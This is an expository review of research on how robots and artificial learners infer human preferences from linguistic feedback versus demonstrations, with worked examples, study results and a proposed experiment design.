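The drivers who taught QuickLAP often asked for a manoeuvre without mentioning a feature. If people usually talk like this, a robot could connect every word to the right quantity and still learn little about its owner, because how much it learns also depends on the kind of remark the owner makes.

### Four kinds of remark

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses three kinds of feedback from research on teaching. Evaluation is praise or criticism of what the learner did, instruction is telling it what it should do or should have done, and description is telling it something about a feature. ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang and colleagues, uses a fourth kind, reasons that explain a choice.

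In the earlier example of two routes past the laptop, route A keeps the mug away from the laptop and close to the person, and route B does neither. The weight on distance from the laptop is θ₁ and the weight on closeness to the person is θ₂.

| Remark | Kind | What it implies about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Good job" (after route A) | evaluation | θ₁ + θ₂ is positive |
| "Go right" | instruction | θ₁ + θ₂ is positive |
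| "It's good to stay clear of the laptop" | description | θ₁ is positive |
| "Going right was better because it kept clear of my laptop" | explanation | θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, mainly because of θ₁ |

"Good job" and "Go right" leave the same tie as a demonstration of route A. The description breaks the tie but doesn't indicate how θ₁ compares with anything else. The explanation also breaks the tie, and it connects the feature to a real choice between options that also differed in other ways.

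### From a remark to a number

Sumers and colleagues reduce each remark to two parts. The sentiment ζ is a number for how positive the remark is, and the target f lists the features it concerns. They then assume that

ζ = f · θ + noise,

and estimate θ by regression. For an evaluation, f counts the features of what the learner just did. For an instruction, it counts the features of the behaviour the person asked for, and for a description it marks the features the person mentioned. The entries of f always add up to 1.

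The experiment was a game for two people. The learner has eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points, but can't see their values. The teacher sees the values and types messages to the learner afterwards.

One teacher wrote "The light-blue squares are high valued." A program that scores the sentiment of social-media posts rated this remark, and the researchers multiplied its rating by 30, which gave ζ = 13. The target is 1 for blue squares and 0 for everything else. The learner starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 for each weight, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The update for blue squares is

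new mean = 25 / (25 + 0.5) × 13 = 12.7

new variance = 25 × 0.5 / (25 + 0.5) = 0.49.

One sentence has cut the standard deviation from 5 to 0.7.

Praise is less precise. Suppose a new learner collects a blue square and a pink circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which has a sentiment of 17. The target is now 0.5 for each shape, and the means of both weights rise to 16.3. The learner is nearly certain of the average of the two weights, but the variance of their difference is still 50.

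These estimates are also too high, since no shape is worth more than 10. The program measures how warmly people write, which is only loosely related to how much they value something. That is good enough for ranking shapes, but a robot that has to weigh a risk to the laptop against a longer route would need more accurate estimates.

### Three learners and their teachers

The researchers first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each. Teachers gave evaluations in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptions in 34 per cent and instructions in 6 per cent, sometimes combining them. They tended to describe features at first and switch to praise as the learner improved, so the most informative remarks came when the learner knew least. Sumers and colleagues suggest that instructions were rare because the best path was hard to put into words. Instructions would probably be more common at a desk,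 where it is easy to say "go right".

They then built three artificial learners. The literal learner uses the regression as described. The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a remark with no sentiment, such as "pink circles", as praise, and after each remark it lowers the weights of the features the teacher didn't mention. The third learner is a small neural network trained on 388 rounds of the human games to predict the weights from the message and the learner's behaviour.

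Another 148 people each taught one of these learners. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| literal | 34.7 |
| neural network | 35.0 |
| pragmatic | 42.8 |
| human (from the first experiment) | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner nearly matched the humans, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. But the human average includes games in which players ignored their teachers, so an attentive person could probably learn more from the same messages.

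*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* also reports how the learners performed on 100 new levels after receiving only one kind of remark, drawn from the whole collection.

| Kind of remark | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| evaluations | 38.7 | 50.4 |
| descriptions | 40.6 | 58.2 |
| instructions | 16.7 | 31.7 |

The learner gained the least from instructions, probably because they referred to a whole corner of the screen ("Top left would have been better"), so every shape there got credit, good or bad.

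Lowering the weights of unmentioned features suited this game, because teachers mostly named the good shapes and seldom described the bad ones. It could be dangerous at a desk, where an owner who says "farther from the laptop" may not mention keeping the cup upright because the robot is already doing so. Lowering that weight makes a spill more likely. The neural network also misinterpreted negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data, and an owner's wishes about a laptop are likely to be negative.

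### When people instruct and when they describe

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain the choice between instructions and descriptions by the speaker's horizon H, which is the number of decisions the learner will make using the remark. In their model, a helpful speaker prefers remarks with a high value of

usefulness = (1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × average reward later.

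In the experiment, a guide advises tourists picking mushrooms. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or plain doesn't change the value. Each patch has three of the nine possible kinds, and the tourist takes one mushroom.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2). The guide could give an instruction, "Take the spotted red one", or a description, "Green is worth 2". The description doesn't help in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, so the tourist has to pick at random. In later patches, a tourist who takes green whenever it is available averages 1.29, while one who was told to take spotted red finds it in only a third of patches, picks at random in the others, and averages 0.25.

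| Patches the tourist will visit | Usefulness of "Take the spotted red one" | Usefulness of "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Ninety-nine people acted as guides and chose 2,772 remarks from drop-down menus. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more than one, and nearly all used both. This suggests that owners who expect to supervise the robot every time will mostly tell it where to go. They may more readily describe what they care about if they know the robot will later work alone.

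A listener can also use the speaker model to infer which weights would have made the remark a good choice. It infers the speaker's horizon as well, partly from whether the remark is an instruction or a description. A listener that took the guides' remarks literally earned an average of 0.79 in later patches, while this pragmatic listener earned 0.94. A listener with perfect knowledge of the weights would earn 1.75.

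The improvement came entirely from instructions, where pragmatic inference added 0.42 on average. A literal listener learns only one action from "Take the spotted red one", while a pragmatic listener also learns something about spots and about red. On descriptions, the pragmatic listener did slightly worse than the literal one, by 0.07, because the guides nearly always told the truth. It models a speaker who cares only about the tourist's reward and would therefore exaggerate, so it allows that "spotted is +1" might mean +2.

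In the game with coloured shapes, by contrast, the pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptions. Those assumptions filled in what typed messages left out, such as whether pink circles were good or bad. The drop-down menus required every guide to state a value, so there was much less to fill in.

### A remark with two purposes

The menus also kept instructions and descriptions apart, but many ordinary requests are both. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" picks out a flight and says something about the customer. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* models such a remark as a mixture:

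P(remark | θ) = α × P(remark as a way to get the best option) + (1 − α) × P(remark as a description of θ).

Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive one. One possible customer likes JetBlue and another likes expensive flights, so both want this flight. To request it, either customer would say the sentence with probability 0.3. To describe their preferences, the first would say it with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.05. The sentence favours the JetBlue fan by 8 to 1 when α = 0 and favours neither customer when α = 1. At α = 0.5, the value used in the paper, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.175, so the sentence favours the JetBlue fan by 2 to 1.

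The researchers collected 2,568 messages from pairs of people playing a flight-booking game. The customer had a weight for each of eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. A computer then had to infer these weights and pick the customer's best flight from each new set of three.

| How the model interpreted the messages | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| only as requests for a flight | 52.8% |
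| only as descriptions of preferences | 57.8% |
| as both | 59.1% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, and knowing three of the eight weights exactly would raise that to 60.2 per cent. So a few typed messages were about as informative as three known weights. The evaluation used the 91 games in which the players communicated best, so typical messages are probably less informative.

The wording helped most at first because customers mentioned their strongest preferences. In later rounds they tended to repeat these, while each new choice of flight provided evidence about all eight features. "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" could mean that the customer likes JetBlue in general, or it could just identify today's flight. With the better interpretation in each round, the model would have reached 62.9 per cent.

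### Learning from what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also use what a person doesn't mention as evidence. The person chooses between two options, says which is better on each feature, and describes the features that mattered. The method assumes that the unmentioned features made no difference to this choice, so it swaps their values between the options and adds the new pair to the training data with the same answer.

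Suppose trajectory P has laptop distance 3 and height 2, trajectory Q has distance 1 and height 1, and the owner prefers P because of the laptop. If θ₁ is the weight on distance and θ₂ is now the weight on height, this choice suggests that 2θ₁ + θ₂ is positive. The same preference with the heights swapped suggests that 2θ₁ − θ₂ is also positive. Both hold if θ₁ is positive and θ₂ is between −2θ₁ and 2θ₁. Training also pushes θ₂ towards zero, because for any given θ₁ that value makes the two answers jointly most likely.

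One answer can produce many comparisons this way. If there are six features and the person mentions one, swapping every combination of the other five gives up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 more comparisons. They aren't independent evidence, because they all depend on the same assumption about the features the person didn't mention.

Peng and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users on a bandit problem, in which each decision is a single choice that doesn't affect later ones. The options were mushrooms with six features, of which one, three or all six mattered. The full method learned an accurate reward from the fewest comparisons, and plain comparisons were the least efficient. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. But the simulated users always listed exactly the features that mattered, which guaranteed that the method was right to treat unmentioned features as irrelevant.

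The researchers then used GPT-4 to convert real messages from the flight-booking game into lists of relevant features. With these lists, the full method still learned faster than a method that used only comparisons, so it can tolerate some imprecision in what people write.

Finally, the researchers recruited 36 people for the mushroom task and assigned 12 to each of three kinds of question. Each person answered 30 questions based on values the researchers had given them. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered.

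Participants who answered the full questions didn't find it significantly harder to describe their preferences than participants who made plain comparisons did. Those who compared individual features without writing a description did find it harder, and took longer. Peng and colleagues take this as support for their view that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. But the full questions included the same feature comparisons plus a description, so they should have been at least as much work. With only 12 people per group, chance differences between the groups are a likely explanation.

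Hwang and colleagues also have a second version of ReCouPLe, with a more cautious interpretation of silence. It requires only that the stated reason account for more of the preference than everything else does. They recommend it when many different reasons could explain people's choices. It suits an owner who mentions the laptop but also cares a little about height.

People sometimes say nothing because they have given up. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot and corrected it physically. They tended to withhold necessary corrections when the robot was incompetent. If the same is true of speech, silence is least reliable as a sign of approval when the robot is performing badly.

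### When the speaker and the robot have different lists

All four reward-inference studies assume that the speaker and the learner use the same features. In the game with coloured shapes, the researchers wrote rules that matched words like "magenta" to colours, and the mushroom guides picked their words from the learner's list. Sumers, Peng and their colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and newer work still makes it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people explain their choices with tags from a fixed set, such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) accepts free-form sentences but assumes that the user's requirements are among those the learner considers.

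Suppose the robot has features for closeness to the person and for height, but none for the laptop. The owner prefers route A only because it avoids the laptop.

| Remark | What the robot infers |
|---|---|
| "Good job" | the owner wants the mug close to the person |
| "Go right" | the correct route today, and the same false preference for later |
| "Stay clear of the laptop" | nothing, or something about the wrong feature |
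| "Going right was better because of the laptop" | neither closeness nor height matters |

In the last row, the owner has mentioned none of the robot's features, so the swapping method swaps all of them, which turns A into B and B into A. In the new comparison, the owner prefers B, which contradicts the original, so training on both comparisons pushes all the weights towards zero. That is correct if the owner cares only about the laptop, but if the owner also cares about height, it weakens what the robot has already learned. The robot could detect the contradiction, or notice that "laptop" matches none of its features, and ask the owner about it, whereas "Good job" would give it no sign of a problem.

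Mixed features cause a less visible error. Suppose the robot has learned the mixtures Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ and takes Ψ₁ to be laptop distance. It shows the owner two trajectories at height 1, the first at distance 3 and the second at distance 1. The owner prefers the first "because it's farther from the laptop", so the robot swaps the two trajectories' values of Ψ₂. The resulting trajectories are both at distance 2, but their heights are 2 and 0. The robot records a preference for the higher one, even though the owner never mentioned height and the original trajectories didn't differ in it.

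Hwang and colleagues object to methods that need a structured list of features. ReCouPLe works without one, but training still has to match the direction for each reason to what the person meant.

### Speech, typing and generated sentences

None of these results comes from people speaking freely. People typed their messages in the shape and flight games, the guides used menus, and Peng's group used typed descriptions as well as simulated users. Researchers also supplied the preferences in all four studies, as they did for the typed corrections in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*. The generated sentences that Yang's group used for training are even less like ordinary speech, because each was written to describe a known feature.

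In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) recorded unscripted speech from 42 people as they told a "trainee robot", played by an actor, which basket to put each item of clothing in. For 26 of them, the actor deliberately made mistakes on six of the twelve items. People often repeated the instruction more loudly or in more detail, and many pointed. One said "No, not that one" as the actor was about to use the wrong basket. The words alone don't identify either basket, so a robot would have to combine them with its own movement and the person's gestures.

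Tone was also an unreliable guide. One participant laughed at the first mistake, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". A learner that relies on sentiment could easily mistake this for approval. However, a screen showed participants where each item belonged, so they had little reason to describe their preferences. The study doesn't show how often people would mention features when correcting a robot in their own home.

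People also differ in how reliably a listener can infer what they leave out. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave language models building instructions that sometimes omitted the colour or number of blocks. One simulated speaker omitted only what the model could infer from the previous step. With the other, that inference was right in 4 of 12 cases. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Asking first therefore earns 5 points with either speaker, while inferring the missing detail earns 10 with the reliable speaker and loses 3.3 on average with the unreliable one.

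Three models from 2025 reported lower confidence with the unreliable speaker but did not use this to decide when to ask questions. Depending on the model, they either asked too many questions whoever was speaking or guessed instead of asking. A robot that treats silence as evidence would need to learn how much each owner tends to leave out, and act on what it learns. It could also make silence easier to interpret by naming the feature it is unsure about before asking for feedback, as the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* does.

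## Whether language teaches better than demonstration

An owner with five minutes to teach a robot can talk to it or move its arm. The clearest evidence about which works better comes from experiments where people teach other people, using variants of the game with coloured shapes.

### Chat against demonstration

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, used a game in which the learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes whose values only the teacher could see. Each corner held five of the 20 objects, and the learner had time to visit only one corner. Circles had positive values, triangles were worth nothing and squares had negative values. Colour determined the size of the value. For half the players, for example, a pink circle was worth 8 to 10 points.

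After each of ten rounds, some teachers typed messages of any length. The others replayed the same round while the learner watched, and their own scores didn't count. Half of all the teachers saw the learner's screen beside the values, while the rest saw only where each object was and what it was worth.

The results cover 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. The highest score anyone could reach was 186.

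| Teaching | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Pairs or solo players | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat | yes | 42 | 100 |
| demonstration | yes | 36 | 98 |
| chat | no | 39 | 59 |
| demonstration | no | 47 | 105 |
| none | – | 55 | 59 |
| none, but the player saw the values | – | 56 | 168 |

When teachers could see the colours and shapes, chat and demonstration did about equally well, differing by 2 points. But scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 50 in both groups, so that difference has a standard error of about 11. The data are compatible with a real advantage of 20 points for either method.

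When teachers could not see the colours and shapes, chat was no better than having no teacher, but demonstration did not suffer. This difference between the methods was statistically significant. Teachers who saw the learner's screen wrote things like "pink is high positive", and about 24 per cent of their words named colours or shapes, compared with about 2 per cent for the other teachers. The others wrote things like "first one was -7" or "top left corner is the best", which was true but of little use in the next round, when the objects were different. Most demonstrators played for the highest score, whatever they could see, and left the learner to work out what the collected objects had in common.

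The learners who tied at about 100 points had learned different things. The researchers estimated each learner's weights from the last three rounds, using a model much like the noisily rational one. Learners who got chat from a teacher with the full view gave pink circles the right weight. Learners who watched demonstrations had a stronger preference for circles in general but a poorer idea of which circles were best. Chat also left gaps, as many teachers named the most valuable object immediately but mentioned only much later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

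### How far this applies to a robot

An owner can't see a robot's learned features, just as half the teachers couldn't see the learner's colours and shapes. The owner can give a demonstration without knowing them, and it provides the same evidence about the reward whether the robot represents laptop distance and height or the mixtures Ψ₁ and Ψ₂. An utterance is useful only if something connects its words to those features. The experiment therefore supports demonstration as the safer choice when that connection is missing.

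The analogy has several weak points. The teacher and the learner both spoke English, so "circles are good" would have worked if the teacher had known to say it. The mug's owner already knows to say "laptop", but the robot can't connect the word to a quantity. The teachers were more like an owner who doesn't know which features the robot uses. A robot that names the feature it is unsure about, as in the study by Merker and colleagues, would help such an owner.

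Demonstration also worked because the learners could see everything that determined the values. A robot with no laptop feature is like a learner who can't see shapes. The experiment had no such learners, and demonstrations would probably mislead them.

The game also made demonstration more effective than it would be at a desk. New objects in each round helped to separate shape from colour and position, whereas an owner's laptop may stay in one place for months. Spatial remarks would be more useful at a fixed desk, because "go right" would still apply the next day.

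### Rules that are hard to show

A learner who knew only that circles were good could score well in this game, which may explain why the two methods tied. In a follow-up with almost the same title, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, varied how complicated the rule was. Each object was worth +1 or −1 and was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which gives eight kinds of object. The researchers measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for the rule:

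| Complexity | What the rule needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one feature | blue is good |
| 4 | two features together | solid pink and hollow blue are good |
| 6 | all three features | a rule that no pair of features can express |

In the example for complexity 4, colour alone reveals nothing about an object's value, and neither does fill.

The first experiment had 416 participants, in 208 pairs. After ten rounds, learners gave the value of each kind of object. Language taught the rules better than demonstration overall, and its lead grew as the rules became more complex. The fitted regression implies that language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the intermediate ones and 3.6 for the hardest, although no method taught the hardest rules well. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on rules that were too simple. For instance,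 if the teacher collected mostly triangles, the learner might conclude that triangles were good and everything else was bad.

The researchers suspected that language worked better because teachers can use it to state a rule, while a demonstration gives only examples of the rule. They tested this with 568 more people at the two easier levels of complexity, hiding the objects' features from half the teachers. This again harmed language much more than demonstration. Even with the simplest rules, chat from teachers who couldn't see the features led to lower total scores than demonstrations did. These teachers also wrote more text than those who could see the features, and one of them listed the value of every object in every round.

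Participants also rated the game's difficulty. With intermediate rules, demonstrators found it easy but their learners found it hard. When teachers used language, they and their learners both found the game easy if the teacher could see the features and hard otherwise. An owner who teaches a robot by demonstration may therefore think the lesson went well when the robot has learned little.

"Keep the mug away from my laptop" is like a rule of complexity 1, where language had only a small advantage over demonstration. "Keep a full mug far from the laptop and an empty one near it" would be a rule of complexity 4, the sort that language conveyed much better. The usual reward function is a weighted sum of features, and no weighted sum of distance and fullness can express this preference. The calibrated features of Forsey-Smerek's group can express it, and one of their participants stated such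 a preference in a single short sentence.

These experiments didn't test amounts, such as how many centimetres of clearance are enough. Sumers's group also points out that people still teach much of music, dance and sport by demonstration, even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies.

### Artificial teachers and students

Human language comes with thousands of years of shared conventions. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) tests whether language's advantage depends on those conventions by training pairs of neural networks that start with none. The teacher network receives the value of every colour and shape. The student has to pick the most valuable of three objects, where an object's value is the sum of its colour's and shape's values.

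In the language condition, the teacher sends ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, which gain meaning only through training. In the demonstration condition, it sends two examples, each with three objects and the best choice among them. A harder version of the task has six colours and six shapes instead of three of each.

With three colours and three shapes, demonstration and language did about equally well on the value assignments used in training, but demonstration did better on new ones. There are only 36 possible assignments, and the language pairs had overfitted to the ones they trained on. With four or more of each, language did better. Its performance fell only slightly at six, while demonstration kept getting worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good".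 Going from three of each to six raises the number of possible sets of three objects from 84 to 7,140, but the total number of colours and shapes only from 6 to 12.

This supports the human results on difficulty, but the "language" is a private code that each pair developed over 128,000 training games. The results on the harder tasks therefore show how well language works once teacher and student agree on what the symbols mean. A robot with unnamed features doesn't yet share such an agreement with its owner, and no owner will play that many games to establish one.

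### Demonstrations meant to teach

The artificial teachers also did better when they chose their demonstrations than when a program picked them at random. People choose too, if they know that somebody is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a demonstrator who picks trajectories for what an observer will conclude from them:

P(show τ | R) ∝ P(R | τ)^α.

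Here P(R | τ) is the probability an observer would assign to the true reward R after seeing trajectory τ, if the observer assumed the demonstrator was just doing the task. The number α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours informative trajectories.

In a version of the original desk example with only two routes, route A keeps the mug far from the laptop and close to the person, while route E goes round the front of the desk, far from both. Route E is longer, which lowers its reward by 0.5 for any owner. An owner worried about the laptop gives A a reward of 1 and E a reward of 0.5. An owner who wants the coffee within reach gives A a reward of 1 and E a reward of −0.5.

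| | Chance of E, laptop owner | Chance of E, coffee owner | Odds for the laptop after E |
|---|---|---|---|
| doing the task | 0.38 | 0.18 | 2 to 1 |
| teaching, α = 5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 15 to 1 |

Both owners prefer A when they only want the coffee delivered. An owner who is teaching the robot about the laptop usually takes the detour, E, because it distinguishes the two explanations. If the robot also knows that the owner is teaching, this one demonstration shifts the odds more than the spoken instruction in the earlier example, which was nine times as likely under the laptop hypothesis. Both examples use invented numbers, but they show that whether language teaches better can depend on the kind of demonstration it is compared with.

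Ho and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Those who had to show a partner where the goal was took a route that ruled out the other goals an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid on which some colours of tile were safe and others cost points. Those doing the task took efficient paths, while those demonstrating it visited more kinds of safe tile and sometimes looped back and forth between them. On average, the demonstrators returned 1.38 times to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for those doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' paths than from the others', even though it assumes that the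 demonstrator is only doing the task.

By contrast, 75 per cent of the demonstrations in the second experiment of Sumers and colleagues earned the highest possible score, so most teachers were apparently just playing well. With only eight seconds, they may have had little time for detours, which carried no penalty on Ho's grid. Language may therefore have beaten a weaker form of demonstration than people can give. The feature traces of Bobu and colleagues are at the opposite extreme, since their only purpose is to teach.

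### What the robot studies compared

Robot studies seldom use demonstration as the rival at all:

| Study | Feedback tested | Rival | Source of the utterances | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | typed remarks | preference comparisons | participants | 10 | survey scores 23.9% higher, 11.3% less time per query |
| Hirota and colleagues | remarks on chosen trajectories | remarks on random trajectories | participants | 10 | survey scores 8.31% higher |
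| Abi Nader and colleagues (QuickLAP) | steering with speech | steering alone | participants | 15 | error of 0.46 against 0.58 |
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (FLEX) | typed corrections | two other language-based methods | participants | 12 | higher ratings for understanding intent |
| Hwang and colleagues (Masked IRL, real arm) | demonstrations with instructions and masks | demonstrations with instructions | generated | 2 experts, demonstrating | shortfall in reward 44.8% smaller |
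| Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (ReCouPLe, four tasks) | comparisons with reasons | comparisons alone | a program | none | 96.0% correct against 53.3% |
| Yow and colleagues (ExTraCT) | matching to templates | a trained language method | an existing dataset | none | 86% of object corrections right against 53% |

None of these studies, including those from 2025 and 2026, compares language alone with demonstrations alone at equal human effort. Several show that language helps when added to behaviour, but not that it teaches better than demonstration. The FLEX paper argues that language is better than demonstrations for specifying features, but a direct test would have used the original ALGAE for comparison, without the user's corrections.

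Preference comparisons are easy to beat as a way of teaching, because each one carries at most one bit of information. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how easy. They trained a simulated household robot to follow any weighting of five named objectives, such as speed, safety and exploration, then inferred the weights from different kinds of human feedback. Similarity measures how closely the inferred weights match those set by experts, with 1 being a perfect match. The win rate is how often people picked the resulting behaviour as the better fit for a described situation, where guessing gives 0.5.

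| Feedback | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| one demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| one instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 comparisons of pairs of trajectories | 0.935 | 0.650 |

One demonstration gave better weights than 50 ordinary comparisons. A method that beats comparisons query for query could therefore still lose to demonstration.

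This is also a rare comparison of language alone with demonstration alone. Demonstration came closer to the experts' weights, but people preferred the behaviour produced by the instruction slightly more often.

The similarity scores are less impressive than they look because weights can't be negative in this system. A guess of equal weights scores 0.63 when the experts divide the weight evenly between two objectives. The researchers also tried four ways of prompting ChatGPT, and the other three scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The objectives had names and definitions from the start, so the comparison doesn't cover learned features.

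One demonstration also doesn't take the same effort as one sentence. The human experiments have a similar problem, since the chat teachers of 2020 could write for as long as they liked while a replay lasted eight seconds. Earlier training also affects how much effort a correction takes. In *RT-H* (2024), a user can correct a robot with a short phrase describing a motion. The robot only has to learn when to use that phrase, because earlier training on labelled robot data has already taught it how to carry out the motion.

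### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give each person the same amount of time with the same robot arm. One group would only speak. A second would demonstrate the task as they normally would. A third would demonstrate it after hearing, as Ho's participants did, that a learner will apply the lesson in a different setting. A fourth could demonstrate first and then correct the details in words, as Sumers, Ho and Griffiths suggest.

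The measured teaching time should include failed attempts and time spent thinking. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) already measures the total time people spend demonstrating and how often they fail. The hours spent preparing the robot to understand language should be reported separately. In the speech group, the language model should receive the words and the scene but no record of the owner's movements. The "language-only" version of QuickLAP did receive such a record.

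Each group should teach two versions of the robot. One would have features whose names and code somebody has checked. The other would have learned features, linked to words by training on other people's descriptions. If language teaches better than demonstration only with the first version, the problem is grounding. If demonstration teaches better with both, the problem lies in what people say or in what words can convey.

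The owners should bring their own preferences, including some about amounts and some that depend on context. Afterwards the researchers would rearrange the desk, ask each owner to choose between pairs of new trajectories, and count how many choices the robot predicts correctly. The main risk of demonstration is that the robot learns the right route for the wrong reason, and a test at the original desk would not reveal this.

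Such a study would need more people than robot experiments usually have. If scores vary as much as they did in the 2020 game, it would need about 100 people per group to detect a 20-point difference four times out of five. If everyone tries both methods and their two scores are moderately correlated (0.5), it would need about 50 people in total. With only 12 people, the difference would have to be about 40 points to be detected as reliably, which is roughly how much chat scores dropped when teachers couldn't see the colours and shapes.
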